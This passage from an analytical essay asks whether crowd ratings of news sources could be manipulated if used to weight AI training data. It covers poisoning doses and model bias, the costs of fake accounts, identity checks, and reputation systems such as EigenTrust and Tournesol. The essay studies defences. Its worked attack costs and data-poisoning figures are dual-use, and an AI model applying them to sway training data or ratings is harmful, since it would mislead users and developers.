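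The same change would have far less effect on other models. In the tuned version of that small model, the bias would rise from 5.5 to 7.4 points. In the 1.3-billion-parameter base model it would rise from 18.7 to 19.0, and in the tuned version of that model it would fall from 3.3 to 2.6, which is probably noise. So a campaign could change a source's weight exactly as intended and still have no visible effect on the finished model.

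A tenfold increase is also hard to get from votes. In the earlier example, 81 fake accounts raised a site's rating from 0.30 to just above 0.50. If the developer made each site's weight proportional to its rating, the site's share would rise from 0.01 per cent to about 0.017 per cent. For a tenfold increase, the developer would have to choose a much steeper rule, such as using pages from the best-rated sites ten times as often as pages from the worst.

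An attacker gains more when ratings are used as a cut-off, because moving a site from just below it to just above it adds all the site's pages to the training data. In Graf's largest base model, planted text making up 0.001 per cent of the data produced a shift of 11.2 points, and a hundred times as much produced a shift of 19.0, so most of the effect came from being in the data at all. The attacker's advantage from a cut-off is awkward for developers, because the survey evidence on crowd ratings supports dropping the worst sites much more than it supports fine distinctions between the rest.

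These calculations cover only attempts to promote a source. A brigade could also vote a truthful site out of the data, leaving fewer pages to contradict a false claim. Graf and colleagues did not test what that would do.

### Why a real news source would have less effect

Graf's team wrote its texts to change one preference, and a news source with the same share of the data would probably change it much less. Each experiment used 40 short texts, all stating directly that one company was better than its rival. With texts of roughly 50 tokens each, the smallest model must have trained on every text about 130 times at the middle dose and 1,300 times at the highest. The test sentences also made the same kind of comparison as the planted texts.

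A news site covers thousands of subjects and rarely repeats a claim in the same form. If it supplies 0.1 per cent of the tokens and devotes one article in a thousand to a dispute, its text on that dispute is 0.0001 per cent of the data, a tenth of Graf's lowest dose. Many of those articles may report the facts fairly or quote both sides. News also looks more like the unlabelled text, which had no effect on the largest model after tuning.

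Some evidence suggests that real news text can change a model when there is enough of it. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues reported six studies of how governments influence models through the media they control. They found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training data, and further training on such material made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

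The training experiment is the stronger evidence that state media can change a model, because the researchers controlled what the models were trained on. But further training on one kind of material gives a model a more concentrated dose than including that material as a small share of a huge mixture. The language comparison uses real products, but Chinese and English web text differ in many ways besides the amount of state media. Neither result shows how much a model would change if a source's rating rose by a given amount.

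Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web text for training models, for 1,183 web addresses of state and public media. These outlets, which include independent broadcasters such as the BBC, supplied 0.36 per cent of English pages in 2013, about 0.6 per cent in early 2017 and 0.19 per cent in 2025. Their share was much higher in some languages with little text online, reaching 17.8 per cent in Uyghur and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian. In those languages, a rating that changed the weight of a few state outlets could change much of a model's training text.

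The balance among these outlets also shifted without any votes. Government-controlled outlets published 39 per cent of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the final jump occurred because independent publishers blocked web crawlers while most controlled ones did not. These figures use the outlets' 2025 classifications for every year. With the 2022 classifications, the share rose from 33 to 82 per cent. Publishers' decisions about crawlers can therefore change the mix of sources in training data before a developer applies any ratings.

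### Which source a model believes

A developer who trains on source ratings wants the model to give some sources more weight than others, which models already do to some extent. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting claims about an invented person, place or event, each attributed to an invented source. They measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

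The models tended to favour government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A follower count is a community trust signal that fake accounts can inflate, so buying followers might lead a model to favour an account if the count is in its input. This would take effect when the model read the page, without any change to its training.

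Repetition had a stronger effect than the kind of source. When the researchers showed the same social media user's claim twice, the models favoured it over a conflicting claim from a government source. The second copy added no evidence but shifted the result by about 30 points on average. Two copies attributed to different users shifted it by about 34 points. When the researchers named both users above a single copy, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still favoured the government source's claim. The models responded mainly to how often the claim appeared, and hardly at all to how many people supported it.

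An attacker may therefore gain more by having accounts copy a claim than by having them vote for it. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking. Combining such an instruction with further training worked better. In one 4-billion-parameter model, it reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent and kept most of the original preference between sources.

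Schuster and colleagues used invented sources so that a model's opinion of a real newspaper would not affect the results, which makes their experiment weak evidence of how a model would treat the BBC or a familiar Reddit community. Most of the tests also forced the models to choose an answer. When the researchers let them say that the question could not be answered, most models still usually chose a side, and 11 of the 13 kept the same ranking of sources. The researchers think the models picked up these preferences from human judgements of credibility in their training data, but they did not test whether changing those judgements would change the preferences.

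## Does verifying identity stop it?

A developer can try to prevent fake ratings by checking at registration that each account belongs to a different person. Douceur's argument implies that the check must use evidence from outside the website. The usual kinds, from weakest to strongest, are an email address, a phone number, an identity document, a body scan and attendance in person. Stronger checks generally make a second account more expensive, but they also turn away more honest raters.

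### Email addresses

An email check proves only that somebody can read a mailbox. Free providers open mailboxes for anyone, and the owner of an internet domain can create any number of addresses under it. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) draws on an older Google study that put email accounts at $5 per thousand. At that price, the 81 accounts in the earlier example would cost about 40 cents.

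A site can instead accept addresses only from chosen domains, such as those of universities. The check then relies on the university to know who its members are, and an attacker who wants a second account has to get a second address from the institution. This might suit a panel of scientists, but it would shut out nearly everyone else. It also reveals to the site where each rater works or studies.

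### Phone numbers

A phone check proves that somebody could read a text message sent to a particular number. X uses one for Community Notes, where a rater needs an account at least six months old and a number from a carrier that X trusts, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes. The paper priced a number at $3 a month, based on cheap American prepaid plans, and the labour of casting a vote at five cents, so ten votes from ten accounts would cost $30.50.

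Fake verifications sell for much less. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks vendors who keep thousands of SIM cards and sell the codes that websites send to those cards. It covers more than 500 sites, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The table applies the index's averages for the year to July 2025, and the $3 assumption, to the 81 accounts.

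| What the attacker buys | Price per account | 81 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One code for X, world average | $0.10 | $8 |
| One code in the US, average across sites | $0.26 | $21 |
| One code in Australia, average across sites | $3.24 | $262 |
| One code in Japan, average across sites | $4.93 | $399 |
| A US prepaid number for one month | $3 | $243 |
| The same number for six months | $18 | $1,458 |

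The ten-cent price and the $3 assumption differ partly because they are for different things. Ten cents buys one code to open an ordinary account on X, and the code may go to a virtual number, which many sites now block. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 per cent with another, largely because of the difference between virtual numbers and physical SIM cards. So ten cents is probably too little for an account that can rate notes.

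The three-dollar estimate may be too high if the vendor already owns physical SIM cards, because it can sell codes from the same card for hundreds of other sites. If the attacker has to keep each number for all six months, the estimate may be too low. Even the highest total in the table is less than the $2,500 a month that one agency charges for mentions on Reddit.

The price per account also falls if a site lets several accounts share a number. Maleki and colleagues give the cost of *g* accounts as

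K·⌈g/m⌉ + g·c

where K is the price of a number, m is how many accounts it can support, c is any other cost per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. If five accounts can share a $3 number and there are no other costs, the attacker needs 17 numbers for 81 accounts and pays $51 instead of $243. Using published prices for phone verification, the researchers found that estimates which ignore sharing overstate an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also cite the Google study's finding that 58 per cent of abusive accounts used numbers that supported five or more.

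Limiting how many accounts can share a phone number stops an attacker from spreading the price of one number over many fake accounts, while a person with one account pays no more than before. X requires a unique number for each Community Notes contributor, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). But under a limit of one account per number, only one member of a family that shares a phone can have an account.

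If each account has to pass a check only once, an attacker can keep accumulating accounts. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) proposes requiring a new check on every account in each period, in which a device completes a calculation that extra processors cannot speed up. This prevents attackers from stockpiling accounts, but they can still rent more computers to maintain more accounts at once. In the paper's example, an attacker with 1,000 processor cores could still control 41 per cent of the active identities in a network with 10,000 honest devices.

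Phone checks exclude people without a phone of their own and people whose carrier the site does not trust. They also reduce privacy, because a number can link a person's accounts on different sites. In Japan and Australia, photo ID rules for SIM cards help keep the price of fake accounts high, but a site gains little from this if it also accepts numbers from countries where verifications cost a few cents.

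### Identity documents

A passport or driving licence is evidence that a state has registered a person under the name on it. Many sites check a photograph of the document, sometimes with a selfie of the person holding it. Adler and colleagues warn that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie with a fake licence, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

Some passports and identity cards contain a chip with data that the issuing state has signed cryptographically. A forger cannot copy that signature onto invented data, so an attacker needs another genuine document to pass a chip check. A second identity may therefore cost no more than a convincing image on a site that accepts photographs, but on a site that reads chips, the attacker has to pay someone for the use of a real passport.

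About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees often struggle to get or keep one. People who have documents must give the site their legal name to be verified. Community Notes gives its contributors automatically generated aliases to protect them from retaliation, and Selvam and colleagues say requiring a verified real-world identity would conflict with that aim.

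### Body scans

A biometric system measures a feature that people cannot easily change, such as the pattern of the iris, and compares it with every scan already on file. A match suggests that the person has enrolled before. This is harder than comparing a face with a passport photograph, because the system must compare each newcomer with every existing member. If two strangers' scans match by chance with probability *f*, a system with *N* members wrongly rejects a newcomer with probability

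1 − (1 − f)^N

With ten million members and one false match in every billion comparisons, the system would reject about 1 per cent of honest applicants.

Registering a second identity in an iris-scanning system requires another person's eye, as long as the scanner works as claimed, which is difficult for outsiders to check. World, formerly Worldcoin, runs the best-known iris system and has published the design of its scanner, the Orb, but Adler and colleagues note that this does not fully settle whether the hardware is sound.

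Biometric scans exclude fewer people than identity documents do, since almost everyone has an iris or a fingerprint. Error rates can differ between demographic groups, however. If a scan is stolen, the loss of privacy may be permanent, because a person can replace a password but not an iris. Regulators in several countries have investigated or restricted Worldcoin, and some later lifted their restrictions.

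### Attendance in person

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, has argued since 2008 for a check that needs no documents or scans. *Coercion-Resistant E-voting and Proof of Personhood* (Merino and Ford, 2025) describes it as a "pseudonym party". People gather in an enclosed area before a deadline, the organisers close the doors, and each person receives one token on the way out. Nobody can be in two places at once, so simultaneous events in many towns would give each person at most one token. The Encointer project has run in-person checks of this kind in Zurich.

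An attacker needs another person to attend the event for each extra token. Selvam and colleagues use California's minimum wage, $16.90 an hour, to price a vote. If a hired attendee earned that wage for two hours at the event, each token would cost about $34, and 81 tokens would cost about $2,700. The attacker would have to pay again whenever the tokens expired.

Some schemes let members miss meetings, which makes fake identities cheaper to maintain. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) points out that if members have to attend only half the time, one hired person per meeting can maintain two fake identities. If a scheme pairs members online to verify each other, two fakes may be paired and approve each other without anyone attending. Ford's parties avoid both problems because people receive a token only for an event they attend.

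Attendees don't have to give their names, though neighbours may see who was there. The check excludes people who are ill, caring for someone, working that day or living too far away. Merino and Ford compare the parties to concerts, festivals and religious services, which people attend without being paid. Fewer people are likely to make the trip to rate news websites.

### When a stricter check makes an attack easier

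Driving away honest raters also reduces the number of votes an attacker needs. Suppose the site in the earlier example replaces a check that costs $3 to beat with one that costs $30, and nine in ten honest raters leave. If those who stay vote like those who left, the attacker needs 9 accounts instead of 81, and the cost rises only from $243 to $270. A brigade of volunteers, which doesn't pay for fake identities, would need 9 people instead of 81, so the stricter check would make its attack easier.

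The number of raters an identity check would drive away matters as much as how hard the check is to beat. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that stronger identity checks would exclude legitimate contributors, but they do not estimate how many.

### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

To count people without identifying them, a site could ask for the personhood credentials that Tang recommends. In the version that Adler and colleagues propose, each issuer gives a person at most one credential.

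Suppose a passport office issues the credentials. A woman presents her passport, and the office checks that nobody has already used the passport number to get a credential. The office records that the number has been used, but not which credential she received. She keeps the credential on her phone.

When she joins a rating site, her phone can combine a secret in the credential with the site's name to make a code. It sends the code with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the code comes from a valid credential and reveals nothing else. If she tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same code and the site refuses her. Another site receives a different code, so the two sites cannot use the credential to link her accounts, even if they compare records with the passport office. They may still recognise her by other means, such as her browser details.

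The cryptography does not protect the site from a dishonest or careless issuer. The site has to trust the passport office to check for duplicates and not to create credentials for its own use. The woman has to trust it not to keep extra records when she enrols, and to give her a replacement if she loses her phone. An issuer can also silence people by refusing them credentials. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, but the system's privacy limits what auditors can learn from the votes. Auditors who suspect that 10,000 votes came from invented people have no names to investigate.

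Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, so that no single institution decides who counts as a person. Someone could then hold one credential from each. If a rating site accepted five issuers and did not check for overlap, 17 people could cast 81 votes. The researchers accept this because the number of credentials per person would still be limited. They also suggest short expiry dates, so that a stolen or sold credential soon stops working.

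Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that first developed World ID, World's credential. The paper says it endorses no particular system, and its authors disagree about whether to rely on documents, scans or personal connections.

### How many people have such credentials

World ID was by far the largest system for which Adler and colleagues gave figures. Worldcoin announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, fewer than one for every thousand people in the world. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena, a cryptocurrency network, had several thousand. British Columbia's government was already issuing a similar credential. These figures are too old to show how many people hold credentials in 2026, and sign-ups do not show how many people use them.

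Large sites can require much less of their raters. In July 2026, Selvam and colleagues wrote that Community Notes required a verified phone number and an account of a minimum age, but not a personhood credential. A site that required one would have to wait until many users had credentials, or accept far fewer raters.

### Renting and coercing real people

A personhood credential shows that a person exists, but not that the person decides how to vote. Ford's main evidence is the history of Idena, a network whose members proved they were human by going online at the same time and solving several puzzles within two minutes. The puzzles appear to have kept programs out, but between 2019 and 2022, pools that paid real people to act as "puppets" increasingly dominated the network.

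Idena paid its verified members in cryptocurrency, so pool operators could profit from each person they recruited. A rating site would not normally pay its raters, but a marketer or a government could pay them. Idena is strong evidence that people will rent out their status as verified humans, but weaker evidence of what they would charge to rate a news site.

Other people vote under pressure. In a user study that Merino and Ford describe, 26 per cent of participants said that they or someone they knew had experienced some form of voter coercion. The reported coercers included spouses, colleagues, labour unions and party members. In *Democratic Voting in DAOs*, a talk on online organisations that govern themselves by vote, Ford (2026) calls real resistance to coercion "mandatory".

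Ford's remedy is to give people fake credentials as well as real ones. Each person enters a supervised private booth, where a kiosk prints one real credential and as many fakes as the person wants. Both kinds appear to work, but the system discards votes cast with a fake. The voter knows which is which from the order of printing, but cannot prove it to anyone afterwards. An employee can therefore hand a fake to a bullying manager, and a vote buyer can't tell whether a purchased vote will count. Ford argues that issuing credentials online only moves the problem to enrolment, which the manager could watch.

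The user study suggests that most people can follow the procedure. Ninety-six per cent understood what fake credentials were for and 76 per cent created at least one, but only 53 per cent said they would do so in real life. The others would have only their real credential to hand over. The study was about voting, and people may take more care over a vote than over a rating.

Fake credentials would also conflict with the openness of a system like Community Notes. X publishes its ratings after 48 hours so that outsiders can check the scoring, and a vote buyer could use the same data to confirm that a rater had voted as agreed. A site would have to stop publishing each rater's history to hide which votes it discarded. Researchers could then still verify the total, but not look for suspicious patterns in individual accounts.

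### States that invent people

Instead of renting identities, a government could create them by issuing genuine passports to people who do not exist, then use the passports to obtain personhood credentials. A document check would find nothing wrong, because the right authority had signed the passports. Adler and colleagues warn that any issuer might create fraudulent credentials for its own purposes. Using invented citizens to rate news sources is a risk that follows from how issuing works, not a documented attack.

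A developer could cap the combined weight of raters whose credentials come from one government. This would limit the damage but also reduce the influence of the country's real citizens. If raters had to attend in person abroad, the government would find it harder to fake their attendance, but few real citizens could make the trip.

### Verified accounts run by AI

A person can also pass the check honestly and then give the account to an AI agent, a program that uses websites on its own. Adler and colleagues concede that their credentials do not prevent this. They suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours, though a careful user could limit the agent to normal waking hours.

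The credential would still limit each person to one vote per source. But an agent could rate thousands of sites that its owner had never visited, and many owners might use the same model. The agents' ratings would then share that model's errors and might carry little more information than a single rater's. A developer who wanted human judgements would be training on another AI model's ratings, and the credential would prove only that each rating came from a different person's account.

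### Brigades of verified people

Identity checks would have helped against some of the attacks described earlier. Unidan, the Reddit user who voted with five extra accounts, would have had to persuade five other people to help him. The operators of the 381 Orangemoody accounts on Wikipedia would have needed hundreds of recruits.

The Digg Patriots, by contrast, were real people. If each used a single account, they could have passed every check, from confirming an email address to appearing in person. Members of a committed group might also be more willing than casual readers to scan an iris or travel to a meeting. If a developer gave extra weight to verified raters, the group's votes would then count for more than those of honest readers who had not verified.

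## Can a rater's reputation separate honest from hostile votes?

An identity check gives every real person one vote, including brigade members. An operator can also weight each vote by the rater's reputation, which can depend on who vouches for the rater or on how the rater's past ratings turned out.

### How trust spreads through vouches

EigenTrust, the best-known method based on vouching, comes from file-sharing networks, where hostile users answered requests with fake or broken files. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, based each user's opinion of another on past downloads. They subtracted the bad downloads from the good ones and counted any negative result as zero. They then scaled each user's opinions to add up to 1, so that everyone had the same amount of trust to hand out. A computer repeats one step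 until the scores settle:

t⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − a)·Cᵀt⁽ᵏ⁾ + a·p

Here t is the list of all accounts' trust scores and k is the round number. C is the table of opinions, whose entry cᵢⱼ is the share of account i's trust that goes to account j. The ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns, so that each account's sum adds up the trust it receives. The list p is the starting trust, all of which belongs to accounts the operator chose in advance, and a is the share of trust that returns to those accounts in every round.

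Suppose a network has two honest members, Cara and Dev, and two fakes, Finn and Fay. The members of each pair vouch only for each other. If the operator trusts Cara in advance and sets a to 0.2, Cara ends up with a trust score of 0.56 and Dev with 0.44. The fakes get 0 because neither the operator nor the honest members trust them.

Now suppose that Dev carelessly splits his trust equally between Cara and Finn.

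| Account | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 1 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Dev | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Finn (fake) | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Fay (fake) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

One careless vouch gives the fakes 47 per cent of all the trust and ranks Finn above Dev. Trust that reaches Finn circulates between the two fakes and leaves only through the share, a, that returns to Cara. With these settings, the fakes end up with four times the trust that Dev passes to Finn in each round. If a were zero, no trust would leave the fakes and they would eventually hold all of it.

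Opening more fake accounts would not help the attacker. A thousand accounts vouching for one another would share the same 47 per cent, and that total could rise only if honest accounts trusted them more.

Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted accounts essential and warn that they must not include any member of an attacking group. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) call this a major drawback because the method rewards the chosen accounts and penalises the rest.

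### Accounts that behave well until needed

In simulations of small networks where 40 per cent of users were hostile and vouched for one another, EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87 per cent to 10. The attackers did better when they sent good files half the time, with 28 per cent of all downloads being fake.

Attacks were even more efficient when hostile accounts divided the work. Some sent only good files, then passed the trust they earned to accomplices that sent only bad ones. They needed about 400 good uploads to cause 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each account mixed good and bad behaviour. The well-behaved accounts never sent a bad file, so other users had no reason to stop trusting them. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues also found that EigenTrust performs poorly against an attack by two kinds of malicious accounts. The volunteers whom CAMERA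 told to start with uncontroversial Wikipedia articles built trust in much the same way.

EigenTrust gives every newcomer zero trust, so attackers with a bad record gain nothing by returning under a new name. To give honest newcomers a chance, Kamvar and colleagues sent one download in ten to accounts with no trust. They acknowledged that an attacker could fill this group with thousands of throwaway accounts, which would keep spreading fake files and leave honest newcomers almost no chance of selection. They proposed making new accounts harder to obtain, which again requires identity checks.

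### Limiting fakes by their links to honest users

Several later methods use a social network's map of friendships to find fake accounts. *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) sets out the three assumptions behind them. The first is that an attacker can create any number of fakes and link them together but cannot get many honest people to befriend them. The second is that honest users are well connected to one another, and the third is that the operator knows at least one honest account.

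A link between an honest account and a fake is an *attack edge*. A program starts from an account known to be honest and follows links at random for a few steps. If two in every thousand links from honest accounts are attack edges, a ten-step walk has about a 2 per cent chance of reaching a fake. The number of fakes does not affect that chance, because the walk can reach them only through an attack edge.

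The number of fakes that get past such a defence therefore rises in proportion to the number of attack edges, as *Preserving Link Privacy in Social Network Based Systems* (2012) notes for SybilLimit, one of these methods. According to *Survey of Sybil Attacks in Social Networks* (2015), the limit also grows with the number of users, roughly with the square root for SybilGuard, an earlier method, and with the logarithm for SybilLimit. For a million users, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14, so SybilLimit is a large improvement even though the exact limits include other factors.

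The protection weakens quickly when honest people accept requests from strangers. If attack edges make up a tenth of honest users' links, the ten-step walk reaches a fake 65 per cent of the time. *iPersea* (2014), which proposes a defence of its own, warns that attack edges may not be rare in real social networks. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) describes an attack on SybilRank, another of these methods, in which the attacker keeps adding whichever link to an honest user brings the fakes the most trust.

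Even careful users can lose influence if they belong to a small or isolated community. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) reports that these methods in effect rank accounts by how well connected they are to the trusted one, and that tight-knit communities affect the results. A few hundred readers of a minority-language newspaper, who are mostly friends with one another, could look much like a cluster of fakes. Their votes would then count for little, even though they might be the only people able to judge that newspaper.

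Longer walks would reach such groups more often, but they would also be more likely to reach fake accounts. With two attack edges per thousand links, a 50-step walk reaches a fake about 10 per cent of the time, instead of 2 per cent. *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017) describes this danger and reports that some real networks are less well connected than the defences assume.

### Links that cost money

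Honest users can give friendships and vouches for free. Anduin, the marketplace system that Ramji and colleagues tested, counts payments instead. An attacker who wants a seller to look good to a particular buyer must first send money to sellers that the buyer already uses. They proved that an attacker who spends *m* dollars this way cannot raise its own seller's score above *m*, however many accounts it opens.

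In a simulation, taking first place in Anduin's rankings for all 813 buyers cost $8,259. It cost $358 under a common recommendation rule, which counts how many of a seller's customers also buy from the same sellers as the buyer. The two predicted where buyers went next about equally well. The version of Anduin used in the cost test ranked the right seller first for 22.8 per cent of buyers, compared with 23.2 per cent for the common rule. Anduin's advantage is therefore that it is more expensive to attack, but an attacker could still win over the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, for $291.

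The proof holds only if no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's seller. Ramji and colleagues argue that such a payment would reflect genuine service, but an attacker's seller could serve customers well for a few months, earn a good score from their payments and then start cheating. The score would last until the payments dropped out of the 90-day record. The system also makes honest newcomers wait, because a new seller with no customers has no score.

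The design makes a reputation more expensive to buy in a marketplace, but it doesn't work for source ratings, which are free to give.

### Judging raters by their past ratings

An operator could ignore vouches and check whether a rater has been right before. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an "influence limiter" that does this for websites that recommend films, books or articles.

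The website predicts how much a reader will like an item, and adjusts the prediction each time somebody else rates it. When the reader rates the item too, each earlier rater gains credit if their rating moved the prediction closer to the reader's rating, and loses credit if it moved the prediction further away. The site then limits how far each rater's next rating can move a prediction, so that the most harm it could do is the rater's credit plus a small allowance, c/n. Here n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and c is the total damage the operator will accept from all of them.

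Suppose c is 1 and n is 100, so a newcomer's allowance is 0.01. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and the site measures error as the square of the difference between its prediction and the reader's rating. It predicts 0.50 for a film, and the newcomer gives the film a 1. Raising the prediction would increase the error if the reader gave the film a 0, so the limiter keeps that possible increase within the newcomer's allowance by letting the prediction rise only to just under 0.51. If the reader gives the film a 1, the error falls by about 0.01 and the newcomer's allowance roughly doubles.

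A newcomer who was right about eight such films in a row could then move a prediction from 0.50 to 1. If the operator wanted protection against 10,000 fakes, the newcomer would have to be right about 15. Multiplying the number of fakes by a hundred less than doubles the number of films needed, which fits Resnick and Sami's proof that the honest information lost from each rater grows only with the logarithm of n/c. Real raters are sometimes wrong, so they would take longer.

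The limiter guarantees that an attacker with up to n fake accounts can do at most c of *net* damage across all items. A patient attacker can still build up a reputation on many items and use it to do damage on one. A reader who wants good film recommendations overall may accept that, but it would be a poor fit for source ratings, because an attacker could rate cooking sites honestly for a year to promote a single propaganda site.

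Resnick and Sami also point out that the limiter measures only a rating's immediate effect, so any further harm a rating can do by misleading the site's later predictions never counts against the rater. They also proved that a system can withstand unlimited fake accounts only by ignoring every honest rating as well. The operator therefore still needs an identity check to limit the number of fakes.

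### When nobody can say who was right

The influence limiter works because it checks raters against the reader's own later rating, and readers are the authority on their own tastes. A developer who wants to know whether a news source deserves trust has no later rating with that authority to check against.

Fact-checkers could supply the verdicts instead, and the crowd would apply their standard to sites they had not reviewed. This could be useful, but raters who shared the fact-checkers' mistakes would gain influence. Published corrections could also serve as verdicts, although a newspaper that admits its errors would produce more evidence against itself than one that never does. Many disputes about sources concern slant or omission, which no later event settles.

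Without a known right answer, the easiest way to score raters is against the crowd's own eventual opinion, but that punishes people who are right before everyone else. Suppose that 10 of 100 raters notice that a popular health site invents its studies, while the other 90 trust it. If the operator rewards agreement with the final average, the ten's next warning will count for less. They might regain their influence if a journalist exposed the site two years later, but that may never happen. A brigade can keep its influence by agreeing with the majority on everything except its target. Community Notes also filters raters by how well their past ratings matched the outcome, but there have been claims that coordinated groups infiltrated it.

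Resnick and Sami let "the reader" stand for a group that receives the same recommendations. One of Tang's community assistants could therefore score raters by comparing their ratings with its own members' later judgements, and a minority would not have to convince the majority. But these scores would measure whether a source satisfied the community, and a community can be satisfied with a source that is wrong.

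### How Tournesol combines trust and voting

Tournesol is a website where people compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. Its scoring system is the most complete public example of combining reputation with voting rules. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) divides the system into six modules.

The first module gives each user a trust score between 0 and 1. Users with an email address from an approved domain, such as the World Health Organization's, start at 1, and everyone else starts at 0. *Tournesol*, a description of the system from 2023, says that the site's managers maintain the list of domains by hand. Users can also vouch that another person is human and has only one active account. A user with a score of 1 who vouches for *v* people gives each of them

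0.8 / (5 + v)

so a single friend would receive 0.13. The 5 represents an imaginary set of five other people for whom everyone vouches. It means that vouching for a second friend takes little away from the first.

A user's vouches directly give fake accounts a combined weight of less than 0.8, however many fakes the user vouches for. The fakes can raise that total by vouching for one another, but never above 4. A thousand fakes, all vouching for one another, would have a combined weight of about 3.9. This cap fixes the weakness of the max-flow rule, under which the fakes' combined weight could grow without limit.

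The second module converts trust into voting rights for each video. Users with too little trust still get a vote, but the module caps their combined extra weight at 2 plus a tenth of the trusted weight. If 20 fully trusted users have rated a video, all the completely untrusted accounts together get a weight of at most 4. A hundred honest newcomers would get 0.04 each, but if 9,900 fakes joined them, each newcomer's weight would fall to 0.0004. Fakes can therefore take away almost all of the newcomers' influence even when they cannot change the score. A private rating has half the weight of a public one, because outsiders cannot check it.

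The third module turns each user's comparisons into scores, using a formula related to the one behind Chatbot Arena's rankings. The fourth puts these scores on a common scale, since one user may call a video excellent when another would call it fairly good. The system calibrates the scale on the 100 most active users with a trust score of at least 0.1. A single vouch can provide that much trust, so an attacker who compared enough videos might join the group that sets the scale for everyone. The module also shifts the scores upwards, on the assumption that most videos people choose to rate are better than a random one.

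The fifth module combines the users' scores into one score per video, and the sixth converts that score to a value between −100 and 100 for display.

### What a cap on each contributor can stop

The fifth module builds on work by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, on votes in which most people rate only a few of the items. Some items may have no honest raters at all, and then a single attacker can set the mean or the median to anything. They instead require *Lipschitz resilience*, which means that removing any one voter changes an item's score by no more than a fixed amount L:

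|score with the voter − score without the voter| ≤ L

One rule with this property is the regularised median, the value of z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θₙ|

where θₙ is the score from voter n. The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and the pull is strong when there are few voters. Tournesol sets L to 0.1, so a lone attacker can move an unrated video only from 0 to 0.1, even by giving it a million.

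However, F attackers can move a score by up to F·L. Suppose 20 honest, fully trusted users each give a video −1, and a group of equally trusted attackers each give it 10. The table shows the regularised median and the score visitors would see.

| Trusted attackers | Regularised median | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −71 |
| 10 | −1 | −71 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 71 |
| 40 | 2 | 89 |

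The first ten attackers have no effect, but thirty reverse the verdict, even though none of them breaks a rule or individually moves the score by more than 0.1. Thirty employees of an approved university could coordinate this by email.

A smaller group could do the same with fake accounts. If five people with approved addresses each vouched for a thousand fakes, their combined trust would be about 24.5. The allowance for users with little trust would raise their voting weight to about 31, roughly that of the thirty employees. This calculation uses Tournesol's published settings but leaves out its adjustments for uncertain scores. Five thousand accounts vouching for one another would also be easy to notice.

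The cap also limits the influence of honest users. If three careful, fully trusted users each give a little-known video a 1, its regularised median is only 0.3. The same rule applied to news sources would keep a good local newspaper's score close to neutral until about ten trusted readers had rated it.

Tournesol aims for roughly the 20th percentile of users' scores rather than the median, to favour videos that nearly everyone likes over those that divide people. This makes a video harder to promote but easier to suppress, because one hostile vote can offset about four favourable ones. It would therefore help a brigade suppress an accurate but unpopular source.

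Hoang and colleagues tested the system on simulated users, some of whom scored everything the opposite way from the rest. A smaller L protected better against these users, while a larger L gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy. The real site had more than 10,000 active users and 190,000 comparisons by September 2024, so the system can run at that size, but Hoang and colleagues report no deliberate attack on it. Their simulation assumed that every pre-trusted user was honest and that trustworthy users vouched only for one another, so it did not include a careless vouch like Dev's.

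## Does requiring agreement between opposing camps stop manipulation?

A bridging score discounts support that comes from only one side of a dispute, so a thousand like-minded people should gain little by voting together. It does not try to separate honest raters from hostile ones. X and Meta compute such scores for the notes that volunteers write about misleading posts. X also publishes its code and ratings, which researchers have used to work out how an attacker could manipulate the score. Their tests covered short notes on posts, not news sources, and none measured the effect on a language model.

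### How the score separates quality from viewpoint

Raters call a note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X then uses matrix factorisation, a technique familiar from film recommendations, to estimate a few hidden numbers for every rater and every note. The predicted rating of note n by user u is

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n
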